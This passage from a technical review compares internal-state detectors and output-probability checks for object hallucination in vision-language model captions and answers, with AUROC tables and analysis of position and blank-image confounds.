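| Gemma-3-12B | 85.1 → 78.0 | 79.3 → 89.9 | 82.2 → 84.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.6 → 76.5 | 89.1 → 94.5 | 86.8 → 85.5 |

The classifier rejects more absent objects but also more real ones. Part of the improvement comes from correcting LLaVA's and InstructBLIP's tendency to answer "yes" too often. Qwen2-VL didn't have this tendency, and its overall accuracy fell.

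The classifier can also check each word of a caption and make the model choose another if the object it names seems absent from the image. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 60.0% to 58.6% for LLaVA-1.5, from 65.2% to 49.4% for InstructBLIP and from 51.8% to 43.6% for Gemma 3. The signal weakened as the text got longer, so the team hid all but the latest sentence when reading the neurons.

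One of their tests raises doubts about what the neurons represent. It paired photos of objects such as an empty clothes hanger with questions such as "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" The right answer is "yes", although there are no clothes in the photo. The method scored 90–98% on such questions, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But a detector that responds only to absent things should have flagged "clothes", so the neurons may instead respond to whether the question as a whole fits the photo.

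### Do probes work on new data?

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on yes-or-no questions also works on longer descriptions. A plain probe on the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B reached an AUROC of 94.7 on POPE. When it was trained on one part of POPE and tested on M-HalDetect, a set of detailed descriptions in which people had marked the errors, its performance dropped by 32.4%. Rotating, blurring or changing the brightness of the POPE photos lowered its AUROC to 76.9.

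Their own probe collects the outputs of all the attention heads and compresses them into 256 numbers, $z$. Training minimises

$$\text{BCE}(y,\hat p)+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid \text{heads})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises the information $z$ retains about the head outputs, so training favours dropping details that don't help predict the label. This probe's performance fell less when the data changed, with AUROC going from 96.5 to 88.8 on the altered POPE photos.

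Training doesn't guarantee a better result than a formula. On COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, VIB-Probe had an AUROC of 75.2, about 8 points below the GLSim formula. The tasks differ, though, because VIB-Probe uses the state at the end of each sentence rather than at the object word.

Duan and colleagues tested their probe on a harder transfer, to a new model and new photos at once. It was best at picking out a few clear cases. At a threshold that flagged 1% of real objects, it caught nearly 20% of hallucinated ones. If a model mentioned 1,000 objects, 100 of them hallucinated, the probe would flag about 20 of the hallucinations and 9 real objects, and miss the other 80.

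On the hidden states of a different model, the probe did poorly. To adapt it, the team found the directions along which each model's states vary most. Let the columns of $K_{\text{old}}$ be these directions for the model used in training, and those of $K_{\text{new}}$ the directions for the new one. The probe learns from $h^\top K_{\text{old}}$, and a state from the new model becomes

$$h^\top K_{\text{new}}K_{\text{new}}^\top K_{\text{old}}.$$

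This step needs no labels from the new model. It restored much of the probe's ability to catch hallucinations with few false alarms. Duan and colleagues conclude that VLMs share "generic truthful directions", but the three models they used to develop the method (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2) all use LLaMA-family language models. The product $K_{\text{new}}^\top K_{\text{old}}$ compares the two sets of directions component by component, which makes most sense for related models.

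### A general signal for truth?

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that much of the signal comes from the underlying language model. They trained a probe on each attention head to separate truthful answers from hallucinated ones, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. These scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 between a language model and the VLMs derived from it. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA descendants was still 0.51 to 0.64 when the probes used different datasets. The correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B was close to zero.

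Largely the same heads seem to help check an answer against a text and against an image. Strengthening those heads in the VLMs, using scores from the text-only model, also reduced hallucination. The result for Mistral is less informative than it seems, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary and Mistral may have heads that do the same job in other places.

Research on text-only models gives some support to the idea of a general truth signal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares earlier probes for true and false statements with classifiers that use only the wording. After training on comparisons between numbers, the probes judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while the wording-only classifiers reached 49%. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes carried over well between most kinds of truth, including logical and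 ethical, but failed on lies that tell users what they want to hear. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist.

Other results are less encouraging. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the truth direction depends on the layer and the type of task, and that even simple instructions to judge correctness can change it. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to randomly outside their training data.

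There is good evidence that related VLMs share a signal, but not that a single direction marks truth across all models and tasks. Even a general signal might not show whether a word is grounded. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes on text-only models worked almost as well on text that other models had written, with AUROCs usually within 2 to 4 points of those on the models' own text. These probes must rely on the text itself, since the reading model's states contain no record of how another model came to write it.

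In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing for grounding because their labels depend on whether the model needed the image. They asked each question with and without it. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer a "mirage". If, without the image, the model said it couldn't tell, they labelled the answer as dependent on the image. To keep the probe from relying on the topic, they paired each mirage with an image-dependent answer to a different phrasing of the same question about the same image.

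On these pairs, logistic regression on the hidden states was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that used the difference between the two states in a pair reached 92% and 77%, but it doesn't work on a single answer. The labels are approximate, because a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it.

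Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder. This was inevitable for paired answers, which share an image and therefore an encoder output. But they also found no signal in their larger, unpaired dataset, where the encoder could have helped. The image features that helped Kogilathota and colleagues predict errors apparently don't indicate whether a model will use the image at all.

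## How do internal signals compare with checks on the output?

People who use a VLM through an API usually can't see its hidden states or attention. They can still check its captions using the output probabilities, if the provider shares them, more answers from the same model, or a second model. Some of these checks add almost no computation, while others take longer than generating the caption. The slower ones can detect hallucinations better than the internal signals do.

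### From a word's probability to a second opinion

The cheapest check is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the object word $o$:

$$\text{NLL}(o)=-\log p(o\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the model gives "cake" a probability of 0.60 and "dining table" 0.40, their scores are 0.51 and 0.92, so the table is more suspect. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the words $w$ in the vocabulary:

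$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log p(w\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Neither score separates doubt about the object from doubt about the wording. Suppose a photo clearly shows a sofa, and the model gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.5 each. Both scores are then 0.69, the same as if the model had split its probability evenly between "cat" and "dog". The opposite error, a low score for an object that isn't in the photo, is worse. After "birthday cake on a", the word "table" can be very probable whether or not the photo shows one.

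Sampling methods ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how well the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions between them. Semantic entropy first groups the answers that mean the same thing and then computes the entropy over the groups $c$:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}p(c)\,\log p(c).$$

Suppose a model is asked "What is the cake standing on?" ten times and answers "a table" four times, "a dining table" three times and "a tray" three times. The entropy is 1.09 if these count as three different answers, and 0.61 if the two kinds of table are grouped together. Grouping answers by meaning keeps synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" from raising the entropy, but no sampling method can catch an error that the model repeats every time.

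A model can also judge its own statements. In a method called P(True), it sees its answer again and says whether the answer is correct. For captions it is simpler to ask "Is there a dining table in this image?", as Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, do for every object. They compare the model's scores $\ell_w$ for the various spellings of "yes" ($\mathcal Y$) and "no" ($\mathcal N$), which comes to

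$$p_{\text{yes}}=\frac{\sum_{w\in\mathcal Y}e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_{w\in\mathcal Y}e^{\ell_w}+\sum_{w\in\mathcal N}e^{\ell_w}}.$$

The question is about the object alone, so the choice between "sofa" and "couch" hardly matters. It also leaves out the caption, so the words "birthday cake on a" can't bias the model toward a table. But the model still processes the photo with the same vision encoder, so if it mistook a leather seat for a handbag the first time, it may do so again.

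The last option is to check each claim against the image with a second VLM or an object detector. The second model can catch errors that the first always makes, unless it makes the same ones. An object detector can only check for the object classes it recognizes. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that such checks often have several stages, and a mistake at one stage carries over to the next.

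### Seven scores from a single pass

Chen, Yang and colleagues compared the two cheapest output scores with five internal signals under the same conditions. Six open VLMs described 5,000 COCO photos, always choosing the most probable next word. The team then scored each object in seven ways, none of which needs a second model or more samples. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL2-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Average |
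|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 72.4 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 |
| Entropy | 73.4 | 73.6 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 71.9 |
| Internal Confidence | 78.6 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 69.1 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| Contextual Lens | 79.3 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 | 53.9 | 73.2 |
| GLSim | 83.5 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 79.5 |
| SVAR | 81.1 | 81.4 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
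| PAS | 84.0 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 74.9 | 81.2 |

On average, all five internal signals beat both output scores, but the margins vary. Contextual Lens leads entropy by 1.3 points, and SVAR leads it by 9.4.

The order reverses on two of the newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, GLSim scores lowest of the seven methods, and Contextual Lens falls below entropy. On Gemma-4-E4B, Contextual Lens scores far below both output scores. Internal Confidence also falls below entropy on AUPRC for both models (38.2 to 38.9 on Qwen and 25.6 to 29.7 on Gemma).

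The internal signals also had some advantage from tuning. All of them except Internal Confidence have settings, such as which layers to use, and the team tuned these on 500 labelled photos for the four models outside the LLaVA family. NLL and entropy have nothing to tune. Much of the internal signals' lead may also have little to do with the photo, since a detector that uses only a word's position in the caption scores 79.7 on average.

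Label errors further complicate the comparison, especially for Qwen. Wang and Lai examined 440 objects that CHAIR had marked as hallucinated in Qwen3-VL's captions and found that 127 were marked in error. These included the colour orange, verb forms such as "seated" (which CHAIR had reduced to "seat"), and objects in phrases like "no dog". Chen, Yang and colleagues dropped "orange" from their main results and report that filtering out other non-objects didn't change their conclusions.

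### What the output scores add

A weak score can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the other scores. To test this, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 5,000 other COCO photos, adding the scores a few at a time. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, word position and all five internal signals together had an AUPRC of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for guessing. Adding NLL and entropy raised it to 0.71. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, higher than any single score.

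The gain from adding NLL and entropy shows that at least some of their errors are independent of the errors in the five internal formulas. If they were poorer measurements of the same thing, with the same errors, they would have added almost nothing. So the five formulas miss some information that NLL and entropy capture. The gain doesn't mean that the model's internal states lack this information, because the model computes its output probabilities from the last hidden state.

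The output scores helped less on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 than on the other models. On these two models, SVAR and PAS had already added more to what word position alone could predict.

### Asking the model again

Asking whether each object is in the image takes more work but is much more accurate. Wang and Lai found that the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 90 to 95 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, without any training. They tested it on captions of COCO photos and on AMBER, a benchmark with several times as many kinds of object. The best single-pass score for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the table above is much lower, at 84.0, though it was measured on different captions.

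Leaving out the caption helps a little. When Wang and Lai included it in the question, the AUROC fell by 0.6 to 2.7 points.

Park and Li had found the opposite order in their test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where GLSim classified 81.8% of objects correctly and yes-or-no questions classified 79.5% correctly. About 78% of the objects were real, so a detector that accepted every object would have scored only slightly lower. The published precision and recall imply that GLSim caught about 30% of the hallucinations and the questions caught about 25%.

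The two results are probably compatible. Park and Li counted any answer containing "Yes" as a yes, but chose the cut-off for GLSim that gave the best F1 score. LLaVA answers "yes" too readily, so the answer itself is a poor guide, but the probability of "yes", which the written answer doesn't show, can still rank the objects well. Wang and Lai had to set the cut-off for this probability at 0.75 to reject the most doubtful 35% of LLaVA's objects, and at 0.9999 to do the same for Qwen3-VL. So many of Qwen's probabilities were close to 1 that rounding them to single precision made over half of the AMBER objects tie.

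The questions have a blind spot too. When Wang and Lai asked about the hallucinated objects, the models still said "yes" to 38–56% of them. To catch more of these, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the object word. The probe's training labels came from four rough internal signals, such as how much the hidden state changes when a grey image replaces the photo, so people had to label examples only to choose the layers. The team then ranked the objects by each score and combined the ranks, with a weight of 0.7 for the questions and 0.3 for the probe. These are the AUROCs for objects that came up while their system was writing and correcting captions:

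| Model and data | Hidden-state probe | Questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 90.1 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | 88.2 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, COCO | 91.8 | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AMBER | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.9 |

Questioning the model detects hallucinations better than the probe does in all four cases, and combining the two works better still. Among the objects that the models had confirmed when asked, the probe placed 68–82% of the hallucinated ones in the riskiest 35% of objects, but only 17–29% of the real ones, so it can flag hallucinations that the questions miss.

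In practice, adding the probe to the questions gives a modest gain. The probe changed the decision for only 4.5–10.6% of objects. At the same rejection rate, the combination let through 22 fewer hallucinations on COCO than the questions alone, totaled across four models. On AMBER it let through 8 fewer, which could be due to chance.

### Sampling and self-judgement on visual questions

Tong and colleagues compared an internal detector with sampling methods and P(True) on questions about images. Their detector, FaithSCAN, uses the log-likelihood, entropy and hidden state of each answer token, together with features of the image patches. Small networks compress each kind of evidence $k$ into 64 numbers, $h_k$, and FaithSCAN combines them with learned weights that add up to 1:

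$$h=\sum_k \alpha_k h_k.$$

A final layer turns $h$ into a probability that the answer is hallucinated. Since two of the inputs come from the output distribution, FaithSCAN combines the two approaches.

The labels came from a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which compared each answer with the image and a reference answer. It marked an answer as hallucinated if it contradicted this evidence or added details that the image didn't support. In samples of 100 answers from each of four datasets, its labels matched human judgement 95–99% of the time.

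HalLoc-VQA, one of three datasets in the main comparison, covers objects and scenes. HaloQuest includes many questions with a false premise, such as what colour a girl's earrings are when she isn't wearing any. VQA v2 has everyday questions. The AUROCs were:

| Model and dataset | Entropy | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | P(True) | FaithSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, HalLoc-VQA | 53.6 | 58.3 | 50.9 | 67.5 | 75.4 |
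| InstructBLIP, HaloQuest | 57.8 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 51.5 | 71.3 |
| InstructBLIP, VQA v2 | 62.4 | 56.5 | 50.2 | 70.3 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, HalLoc-VQA | 60.5 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 77.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, HaloQuest | 44.0 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, VQA v2 | 55.3 | 63.0 | 69.3 | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HalLoc-VQA | 68.6 | 55.9 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HaloQuest | 57.3 | 60.6 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
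| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA v2 | 54.9 | 53.2 | 71.2 | 77.7 | 69.5 |

FaithSCAN has the highest score in six of the nine rows. On Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three models, P(True) beats it on two of the three datasets, including by 8 points on VQA v2. Semantic entropy does poorly throughout, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the long, detailed answers being hard to group by meaning.

The comparison also favours FaithSCAN because it was trained on 2,000 labelled examples from the dataset used to test it, while the four other methods had no training. When Tong and colleagues trained FaithSCAN on one of these datasets and tested it on another, its AUROC on Qwen3-VL ranged from 41.2 to 71.7. P(True) scored higher than FaithSCAN in five of the six combinations of training and test datasets.

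FaithSCAN was slower than P(True) but faster than semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. With Qwen3-VL, answering and checking a question took about 17 seconds using FaithSCAN, compared with 12 for P(True), 20 for semantic entropy and 25 for SelfCheckGPT. FaithSCAN doesn't need extra samples, but extracting the internal features evidently takes time too.

### Putting the internal signal into the output

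Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TruthLens*, blur the line between the two approaches in another way. They fine-tune a VLM so that one of its output probabilities shows whether an object is real. For this they use a special token $z$ that the model almost never writes, such as the placeholder for an image. When the model is about to write an object word, its score is

$$S(o)=\log p(z\mid x,y_{<o})-c,\qquad c=-28.$$

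Training minimises $(0.1\,S-r)^2$, where $r$ is 1 for a real object and 0 for a hallucinated one. The target log-probability is therefore −18 for real objects and −28 for hallucinated ones. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.000000015 and 0.0000000000007, so the token still almost never appears in a caption. A second loss term keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original.

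The team trained each model on captions of 4,000 COCO photos, with labels from CHAIR. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROCs on captions (COCO and Objects365) and on questions (CLEVR and SpatialMQA) were:

| Dataset | NLL | Entropy | SVAR | Contextual Lens | GLSim | TruthLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 63.8 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 68.7 | 74.1 | 91.5 |
| Objects365 | 59.2 | 60.3 | 65.1 | 62.6 | 62.4 | 71.5 |
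| CLEVR | 88.7 | 88.5 | 73.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| SpatialMQA | 59.9 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 62.5 | 76.1 |

TruthLens performs best on all four datasets, but its lead is smaller on Objects365, where the team tested it without new training. For the question datasets, the team trained it on examples from the same source.

On CLEVR, the untrained internal signals all score at least 6 points below NLL and entropy. The pattern is the same on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. These short questions about shapes and colours leave few ways to word an answer, so a low probability is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the answer itself. Both models answer about 98% of the questions correctly, so there are only about a hundred errors to detect. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers only 43% correctly, NLL and entropy are slightly worse than guessing.

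Wu and colleagues did not compare TruthLens with sampling, yes-or-no questions or a judge. TruthLens scored 90.6 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO, in the same range as the scores for Wang and Lai's untrained questions.

They do offer an explanation of why output probabilities work so badly in captions. A linear classifier could easily separate real from hallucinated objects by their last hidden states, but NLL could not. They conclude that the vocabulary layer fails to pass the difference on. To measure this, they took the vector $v$ from the average hidden state of hallucinated objects to that of real ones, and computed how strongly the vocabulary layer's weights $W$ respond to it:

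$$\frac{\lVert Wv\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert_F\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The paper reports values between 0.015 and 0.024 for three models and describes them as very low. But a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states, would give about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The vocabulary layer therefore does not respond unusually weakly to this difference.

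A simpler explanation is that NLL keeps only one number. The vocabulary layer turns the 4,096 components of LLaVA's hidden state into about 32,000 scores, and a classifier trained on all of these scores could probably recover most of the information in the hidden state.

### A second model as the checker

There is much less evidence about external verifiers. Park and Li had LLaVA-1.5-13B check the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared its accuracy with GLSim's. The larger model judged 78.6% of objects correctly, about the same as if it had accepted every object. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught only about one hallucination in eight. GLSim judged 81.8% of objects correctly.

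This is weak evidence about external checks in general. LLaVA-1.5-13B is an old model from the same family as the model it was checking, so the two probably share many errors. It also judged the whole caption at once, whereas Wang and Lai asked about one object at a time.

None of these studies compared an internal signal with a strong verifier, such as a much larger recent VLM or a modern object detector, and such comparisons are hard to find elsewhere. The FaithSCAN study used Qwen2.5-VL-32B as a judge, but that isn't a fair comparison because the judge had the reference answers. A fair test could well favour the verifier. An 8-billion-parameter model can already rank the objects it mentions with an AUROC above 90 when asked about them separately, so a stronger model with different weaknesses should be able to do better.

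### Cost and access to the weights

In Park and Li's test, GLSim took 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 8.1 for the yes-or-no questions and 9.3 for the larger LLaVA. Most of the time spent on the questions can be avoided by processing the image once and reusing the result for every question, as Wang and Lai do, but this requires control over how the model runs. With questions alone and a 20% rejection rate, captioning COCO photos took them 14% longer than normal on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7% longer on Qwen3-VL-8B, including the time spent rewriting rejected passages.

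Any model can give written answers to yes-or-no questions. NLL requires the probability of the chosen word, and exact entropy requires the whole probability distribution, which many providers don't share. TruthLens requires access to the weights for fine-tuning, and then the probability of a token that would never appear in a list of the most likely ones.

Users of a closed model could also give its caption and the photo to an open VLM and use the open model's internal signals. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this with four open models, using one to write the caption and another to score it. GLSim did worst with Qwen3-VL as the scoring model, and Contextual Lens did worst with Gemma 4, whichever model had written the caption. The weak results on these two models therefore seem to come from their internal representations rather than their captions, and a user could pick a scoring model that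 works better.

A second model could help to show whether the image supports the word "table", though running it would take extra computation. It couldn't show whether the first model had used the image when it chose the word.

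## How much of a detector's success needs no image at all?

VLMs hallucinate more as a caption goes on. In all six models that Chen, Yang and colleagues tested, hallucinated objects tended to come later than real ones, most clearly in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. A detector could therefore do well by flagging objects mentioned late in the caption, without using the image or even the object's name.

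Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this pattern. A model may infer later objects from the ones it has already mentioned, such as a fork from a cake and plates. It may also describe large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognise, for later. *NoLan* (2026) found that next-word probabilities with and without the image became more alike further into the text, though not steadily, so the image seems to matter less as the caption grows. However, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that changing the image or the text context moved hallucinations to earlier positions, so length itself may not be the cause.

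### Position as a detector

Chen, Yang and colleagues turned the pattern into a blind baseline that scores each object by the number of tokens from the start of the caption to the word. The six-object caption used earlier to explain AUROC might mention a person, a cake, a cup, a dining table, a bottle and a chair, in that order. The hallucinated table would then come after three of the four real objects, and the hallucinated chair after all four. Position would rank 7 of the 8 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the invented detector in that example.

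These are the AUROCs on real COCO captions, where relative position is position divided by the length of the caption:

| Model | Position | Relative position | Best internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.0 (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 84.6 | 83.4 (PAS) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 (PAS) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 79.3 (SVAR) |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 81.0 (SVAR) |
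| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 | 72.7 | 80.2 (GLSim) |
| Average | 79.7 | 80.5 | 81.3 (SVAR) |

On average, position alone scores slightly higher than GLSim and clearly higher than Internal Confidence and Contextual Lens. Relative position beats every internal signal on both LLaVA models, but it requires the finished caption, so a system couldn't use it to stop a hallucination during generation. The internal signals have a bigger lead on AUPRC, where SVAR averages 50.4, position 45.5 and guessing 21.4.

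Position is a weaker baseline on Objects365, averaging 66.0 AUROC against 71.4 for GLSim. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, position scores only about 57 and 56, while the best internal signal reaches about 72 on each. Those signals must depend on something besides position.

Length can similarly predict whether a whole response contains a hallucination. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of VLMs on chest X-rays, response length alone had an AUROC of 78.2. A classifier that used only length reached 84.3, and adding several other features, including confidence and question type, raised this to only 85.8. This is partly because longer responses have more chances to be wrong. If every statement independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a response with 5 statements has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 statements has a 64% chance. On targeted questions, where all the answers are short,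 length scored 44.9, below the 50 expected from guessing.

### Removing the earlier sentences

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores from Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS all have a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with position. Even a perfect detector's scores would correlate somewhat with position, because hallucinations come late in captions. Chen, Yang and colleagues edited the captions to test whether position itself changes the scores.

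They took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and made two separate edits. One removes all the sentences before the object's own sentence. This moves the object close to the start of the caption, but it also deletes the earlier content. The other replaces those sentences with neutral ones of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This deletes the content but leaves the position almost unchanged. If removal lowers the suspicion score by $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ and replacement lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{replace}}$, the share due to position is

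$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}-\Delta_{\text{replace}}}{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}.$$

For example, if removal lowers the score by 0.9 and replacement by 0.3, position accounts for 0.6/0.9, or 67%.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 20% of the change for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal Confidence didn't change, since it ignores the caption. NLL and entropy tended to rise when the earlier sentences were removed, probably because the word became harder to predict.

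This could happen with attention. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the caption so far and 600 input tokens, 576 of them visual. As the caption grows from 20 to 100 tokens, its share of the attention rises from 3% (20/620) to 14% (100/700), and the image's share falls from 93% to 82%. PAS and SVAR would both score the later word as more likely to be hallucinated, although the head still weights all tokens equally.

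The percentages measure how much the scores change, not how much of a detector's accuracy comes from position. A detector could raise the scores of all late words and still separate the real ones from the hallucinated.

The percentages also vary between models. In some models, replacing the earlier sentences changes GLSim's scores almost as much as removing them, so their content matters more than position. Chen, Yang and colleagues found less direct dependence on position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, though SVAR and PAS still depended on it. They found similar dependence in the more recent Qwen3.5-9B, so the problem doesn't seem to be disappearing as models improve.

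### Replacing the photo with a blank image

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors need the image by replacing every photo with a plain grey image while keeping the captions and labels. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, while Contextual Lens and GLSim stayed just above chance. The performance of SVAR and PAS barely changed, and both also kept most of their performance on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP.

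The same formulas can behave differently on other models. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, SVAR got worse without the image, and so did PAS on InternVL2. SVAR was less sensitive to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, removing the earlier sentences changes GLSim's score, and position accounts for two thirds of that change. Yet GLSim hardly works with a blank image. The effect of position on GLSim therefore seems to require a real photo, perhaps because the hidden states of later words resemble the image less. If GLSim only added a penalty for late words, the penalty would remain with a blank image, and GLSim should do about as well as position alone.

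The team also used the blank image to separate language-based hallucinations, which the model still predicts without the photo, from image-sensitive ones. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal signals beat the output scores, NLL and entropy, on language-based hallucinations by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On image-sensitive ones, the output scores matched the best internal signal and beat some of the others by up to 11 points. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, the output scores beat all five internal signals.

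The internal signals therefore beat the output scores mainly on hallucinated words that the model would have written without the photo. One would hope to catch these errors by checking the image. But a word's position can also beat NLL and entropy on them, so the internal signals may catch many of these words just because they appear late.

The way the team sorted the hallucinations also puts NLL at a disadvantage, because a word that the text strongly predicts will often have a low NLL when the photo is present too. The image-sensitive group is harder to interpret, because a plain grey image is an unusual input and may change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the photo's content.

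### Asking for small objects first

The prompt affects the order in which a model describes things. Chen, Yang and colleagues asked for the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements" first and the prominent objects afterwards. They compared the detectors on objects that appeared in both these captions and the ordinary captions for the same photos.

With this prompt, hallucinations came much earlier in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions. SVAR and PAS dropped to near chance, below Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. Position in the caption did no better than NLL and entropy. The results were similar for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. SVAR and PAS declined less on the three newer models.

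This is a realistic request, since a blind user might well want to hear about a small obstacle before the large objects in a room. The opposite request suits the position baseline. When the team asked for the most obvious objects first, relative position had an average AUROC of 81.8, just above the 81.7 of PAS, the best detector. (The published results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are identical for this prompt and the ordinary one, which looks like a copying error. Without that model, relative position and PAS tie at 81.2.)

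### Is position only a nuisance?

SVAR and PAS can still be useful on ordinary captions. If a model relies less on the image as the caption grows, a low SVAR may reflect a cause of hallucination, and position may be a rough measure of the same thing. Correcting for position would then remove some of the evidence. The small-objects prompt is a good argument against this explanation for the LLaVA models, because the caption presumably still takes a growing share of the attention, but that no longer helps much to detect hallucinations.

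Internal signals can also improve on predictions from position alone. In Chen, Yang and colleagues' combined detector for LLaVA-1.5-13B, adding SVAR and PAS made no clear difference, but then adding Contextual Lens and GLSim raised the AUPRC from 53 to 61. SVAR and PAS helped more on the three newer models.

Wang and Lai's yes-or-no questions avoid the problem because they leave out the caption and so give the model no information about where the word appeared.

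### Comparing words at the same position

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) controlled for position directly in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*. They selected a subset of the objects that captions present as being in the image, so that real and hallucinated objects were distributed the same way across the caption. For example, if 10% of the hallucinated objects come between the 80th and 90th tokens, so do about 10% of the real ones. A detector that uses only position can't do better than guessing on this subset.

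These are the AUROCs on all mentions and then on the position-matched ones:

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 81 → 51 | 67 → 50 | 72 → 50 | 69 → 50 | 68 → 50 |
| PAS | 82 → 53 | 67 → 51 | 72 → 51 | 68 → 51 | 68 → 51 |
| SVAR | 77 → 51 | 70 → 62 | 73 → 61 | 67 → 55 | 75 → 68 |
| GLSim | 82 → 63 | 52 → 51 | 54 → 48 | 61 → 56 | 59 → 57 |
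| Internal Confidence | 74 → 69 | 55 → 54 | 63 → 60 | 58 → 57 | 62 → 63 |
| Entropy | 73 → 66 | 66 → 63 | 69 → 65 | 65 → 63 | 61 → 60 |
| Trained on attention to image | 84 → 65 | 87 → 84 | 86 → 82 | 83 → 77 | 86 → 82 |
| Hidden-state probe | 87 → 76 | 90 → 87 | 89 → 85 | 88 → 83 | 92 → 89 |
| Text-only probe | 81 → 65 | 85 → 82 | 83 → 79 | 82 → 77 | 88 → 86 |

On all mentions, PAS scores within a point of position alone for every model, and on matched mentions it is barely better than chance. SVAR also falls to chance on LLaVA-1.5 but keeps some of its signal on the newer models, which fits the blank-image results.

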